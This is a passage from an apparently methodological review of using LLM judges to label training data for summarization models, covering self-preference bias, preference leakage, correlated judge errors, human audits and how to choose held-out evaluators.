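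When two models each compared their own summaries with the other's, the chances they gave their own of being better added up to more than 100%, which is indirect evidence of bias. If one model gives its own summary a 70% chance of being better and the other gives its own 50%, at least one of them is overrating itself. This doesn't show which model is biased. It also doesn't show whether the bias affects judgments of faithfulness, because the prompt only asked which summary the model preferred.

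Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models prefer their own writing because they recognize it. When they trained GPT-3.5 on 500 examples to identify its own XSum summaries, its recognition score rose from 0.535 to 0.896, and its preference for those summaries rose from 0.582 to 0.898.

A simpler possible explanation, though, is that the model carried its new habit over from one task to the other, since both show it two summaries and ask for "1" or "2". The control experiments fit this. After GPT-3.5 learned to pick the longer of two CNN/DailyMail summaries, its recognition score on that dataset fell to 0.169 and its preference score to 0.188, as if it were still choosing by length.

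GPT-4's preference for its own XSum summaries was 0.73 when each summary was labeled with its source, but 0.32 when the labels were swapped. On CNN/DailyMail, swapping the labels lowered it only from 0.94 to 0.89. Prompts for labeling preference pairs should therefore at least hide who wrote each summary.

Self-preference can lead a judge to mislabel a pair only if the judge, or a model that writes like it, wrote one of the two summaries. Ye and colleagues avoided the problem by pairing two outputs of the same summarizer. FeedSum didn't, because Llama-3-70B both judged the summaries and wrote some of them. Song and colleagues group the models when they report which summaries were chosen and rejected, so their figures don't show whether the judge favored its own summaries.

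### Preference leakage

A summarizer can also pick up a judge's preferences from its training data. If the same judge then evaluates the summarizer, it may reward its own style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this on chat models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three larger models judge the copies against each other.

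The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of two judges' win rates for that student. For example, if a student wins 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other judge, the average is 50% and the score is 24%.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. A larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B, showed the same pattern. Both high scores involve Gemini, so the effect may depend heavily on which models are used.

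Li and colleagues then varied the relationship and the training method for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Connection between judge and training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge wrote the answers used for SFT | 23.6% |
| Model from the judge's own series wrote them | 8.9% |
| Model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| Judge only labeled pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

In the last row, which is the closest to automatic preference training, the judge chose between two existing answers, so its own wording never entered the data. Labeling pairs therefore seems much safer than having the judge write summaries for the model to imitate. The speech summarization study carried more risk than most, because GPT-4.1 wrote the summaries for SFT, labeled the DPO pairs and scored the results.

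The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. The students had evidently picked up traces of style. Rewriting the answers to remove style cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

Leakage was also lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and other subjective tasks. Li and colleagues didn't test summaries, but whether a document supports a sentence is a fairly objective question, so faithfulness labels may leak less than these results suggest.

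### What happened to trained summarizers

In FeedSum, Llama-3-8B became less faithful after training on its own overall scores. This looks like the result of shared errors, but the judge was also weak. Its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B, reached a balanced accuracy of only 60.8% on FaithBench, even with FaithJudge's annotated examples. The main experiment can't separate the effect of a weak judge from the effect of using the same model as judge and summarizer.

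In a smaller experiment, Song and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a Google model, on the same labels. Its faithfulness, as scored by Llama-3-70B, fell by 0.051, compared with 0.028 for Llama-3-8B. Gemma's score fell more even though it is unrelated to Llama, so poor labels can do harm without any family connection. But the comparison is rough because Gemma couldn't summarize long documents properly, and the connection may still have added to the harm for Llama.

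The prompt's question about overall quality may also have contributed. In the human evaluation, training on the 8B judge's labels raised Llama's completeness from 0.636 to 0.669 and its conciseness from 0.784 to 0.826. The judge may have rewarded summaries with more of the important facts while overlooking their errors.

FeedSum also reports a successful case of self-labeling. After Llama-3-70B trained on its own sentence and key-fact labels, its faithfulness rose from 0.931 to 0.950 by its own scoring. GPT-4o's scoring showed about half that gain. People didn't evaluate this model. A cleaner test would train two copies of a summarizer, each on labels from a different judge, and have people check the results. The judges would be equally accurate, but only one would be related to the summarizer.

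Training with the clinical method HDSR-PL left contradictions as common as before. Its MedCat detector probably has a blind spot, since a summary can contradict the source using only the source's own medical terms, which MedCat wouldn't flag. That isn't enough to explain the result, though, because nearly all the contradictions disappeared when Seethakantha and colleagues used MedCat to guide revisions directly. DPO may have failed to pass those corrections on. The counts are also so small that a true fall from eight to six could easily have gone unnoticed.

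### Judges and scorers with different weaknesses

Using a judge from another family is the easiest precaution. It should reduce self-preference and leakage of style, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that even a distantly related model is a much better judge than the same model. It helps less with mistakes that most strong models make. Kim and colleagues' four-option results suggest that replacing two weak judges with two strong ones could make their remaining mistakes more alike. The strong judges would usually still be the better choice because they make fewer mistakes in total, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that they are right.

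Combining different types of scorer may make their mistakes more varied. SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv use different methods, but both compare single sentences. An LLM judge that reads the whole document would differ more from both.

SBERTScore and SummaC-Conv disagreed on roughly 30% of Ye and colleagues' pairs. The study didn't measure how often each metric was wrong, but if each was wrong on 30% of all pairs, both were wrong on about 15%, compared with 9% if their mistakes were independent. The agreement filter would keep all of those wrong labels because the two metrics agree on them.

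A developer could also require the judge to quote the passage that supports each sentence of the summary. A simple program can confirm that the quotation appears in the document, so the judge can't invent evidence. To approve "night-shift workers", the judge would have to quote "Tuesday night", and a person could quickly see that the quotation doesn't support the phrase.

A real quotation can still mislead. In the birthday chat, a judge could support "Tom will collect the cake" by quoting his message "I'll get it" and miss that he later withdrew the offer. The prompt should therefore also ask for any passage that counts against the sentence.

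None of the training studies described so far compared labels with and without required quotations, so the closest evidence is indirect. FineSurE requires a reason for each verdict, and its labels worked best in FeedSum, but it also changed the scoring scale and checked each sentence separately. In Li and colleagues' tests on human-labeled chat comparisons, asking a judge to reason step by step only reduced its bias toward related models from 17.8 to 15.6 points.

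### Human audits

People can measure shared errors directly by labeling 200 random pairs before any filtering. If three judges each have a 30% error rate and their errors are independent, all three should be wrong on about five of those pairs. If all three are wrong on 40, their errors are strongly correlated. An agreement filter would keep all 40 wrong labels, and people who checked only the disputed pairs would miss them.

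A random sample may contain too few examples of one kind of error. If the preference depends on an added job title in 5% of pairs, a sample of 200 would include only about ten such pairs. Developers can sample more of the kinds of error they suspect, such as added details, changes from "may" to "will", and missing negations. If the judge is wrong on more than half the pairs of one kind, it is better to remove those pairs than to train on them.

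The UniSumEval annotations cost about \$15 per summary, while Song and colleagues later spent a little under \$2 per summary on human evaluation. At those rates, checking 200 pairs would cost between about \$700 and \$6,000. The cheaper option may not be worth the savings if annotators miss errors, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers often did, especially in confident prose. Having annotators check one statement at a time against the document should help.

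Human labels can also help correct a judge. Li and colleagues used a held-out set of labels to adjust a judge's scores, which reduced its bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points. Rewriting the responses or prompting the judge differently, without step-by-step reasoning, left the bias slightly higher. This was a small test on chat responses, but it suggests that measuring a bias is more useful than asking a judge to avoid it.

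### Choosing a held-out evaluator

A held-out evaluator, which labels none of the training pairs, is not necessarily independent of the labeler. Ye and colleagues did not use AlignScore to label their pairs, but it works much like SummaC-Conv, which they did use. A good held-out evaluator differs from the labeler in method, training data and model family, and has no role in choosing settings or deciding when to stop training.

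The judge should be at least as capable as the summarizer. In Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, LLM judges scored models less accurate than themselves too high, particularly those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They scored more accurate models too low. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against correct answers.

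For trained summarizers, this check has to cover the model both before and after training, because training can change the share of errors that the evaluator catches. Suppose 30% of summaries are unfaithful before training and the evaluator catches 60% of them. Ignoring false alarms, the measured rate is 18%. Training then removes mainly the errors that the labeler detects. If the evaluator tends to miss the same errors as the labeler, it might catch only 30% of the unfaithful summaries that remain. With 25% of summaries still unfaithful, the measured rate would be 7.5%. The measured rate would have fallen by more than half, while the true rate fell by a sixth.

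A small human evaluation can reveal errors that the judge shares with the summarizer if it samples the summaries that the automatic evaluators passed as well as those they flagged. The same annotators should check both models' summaries of the same documents without knowing which model wrote which.
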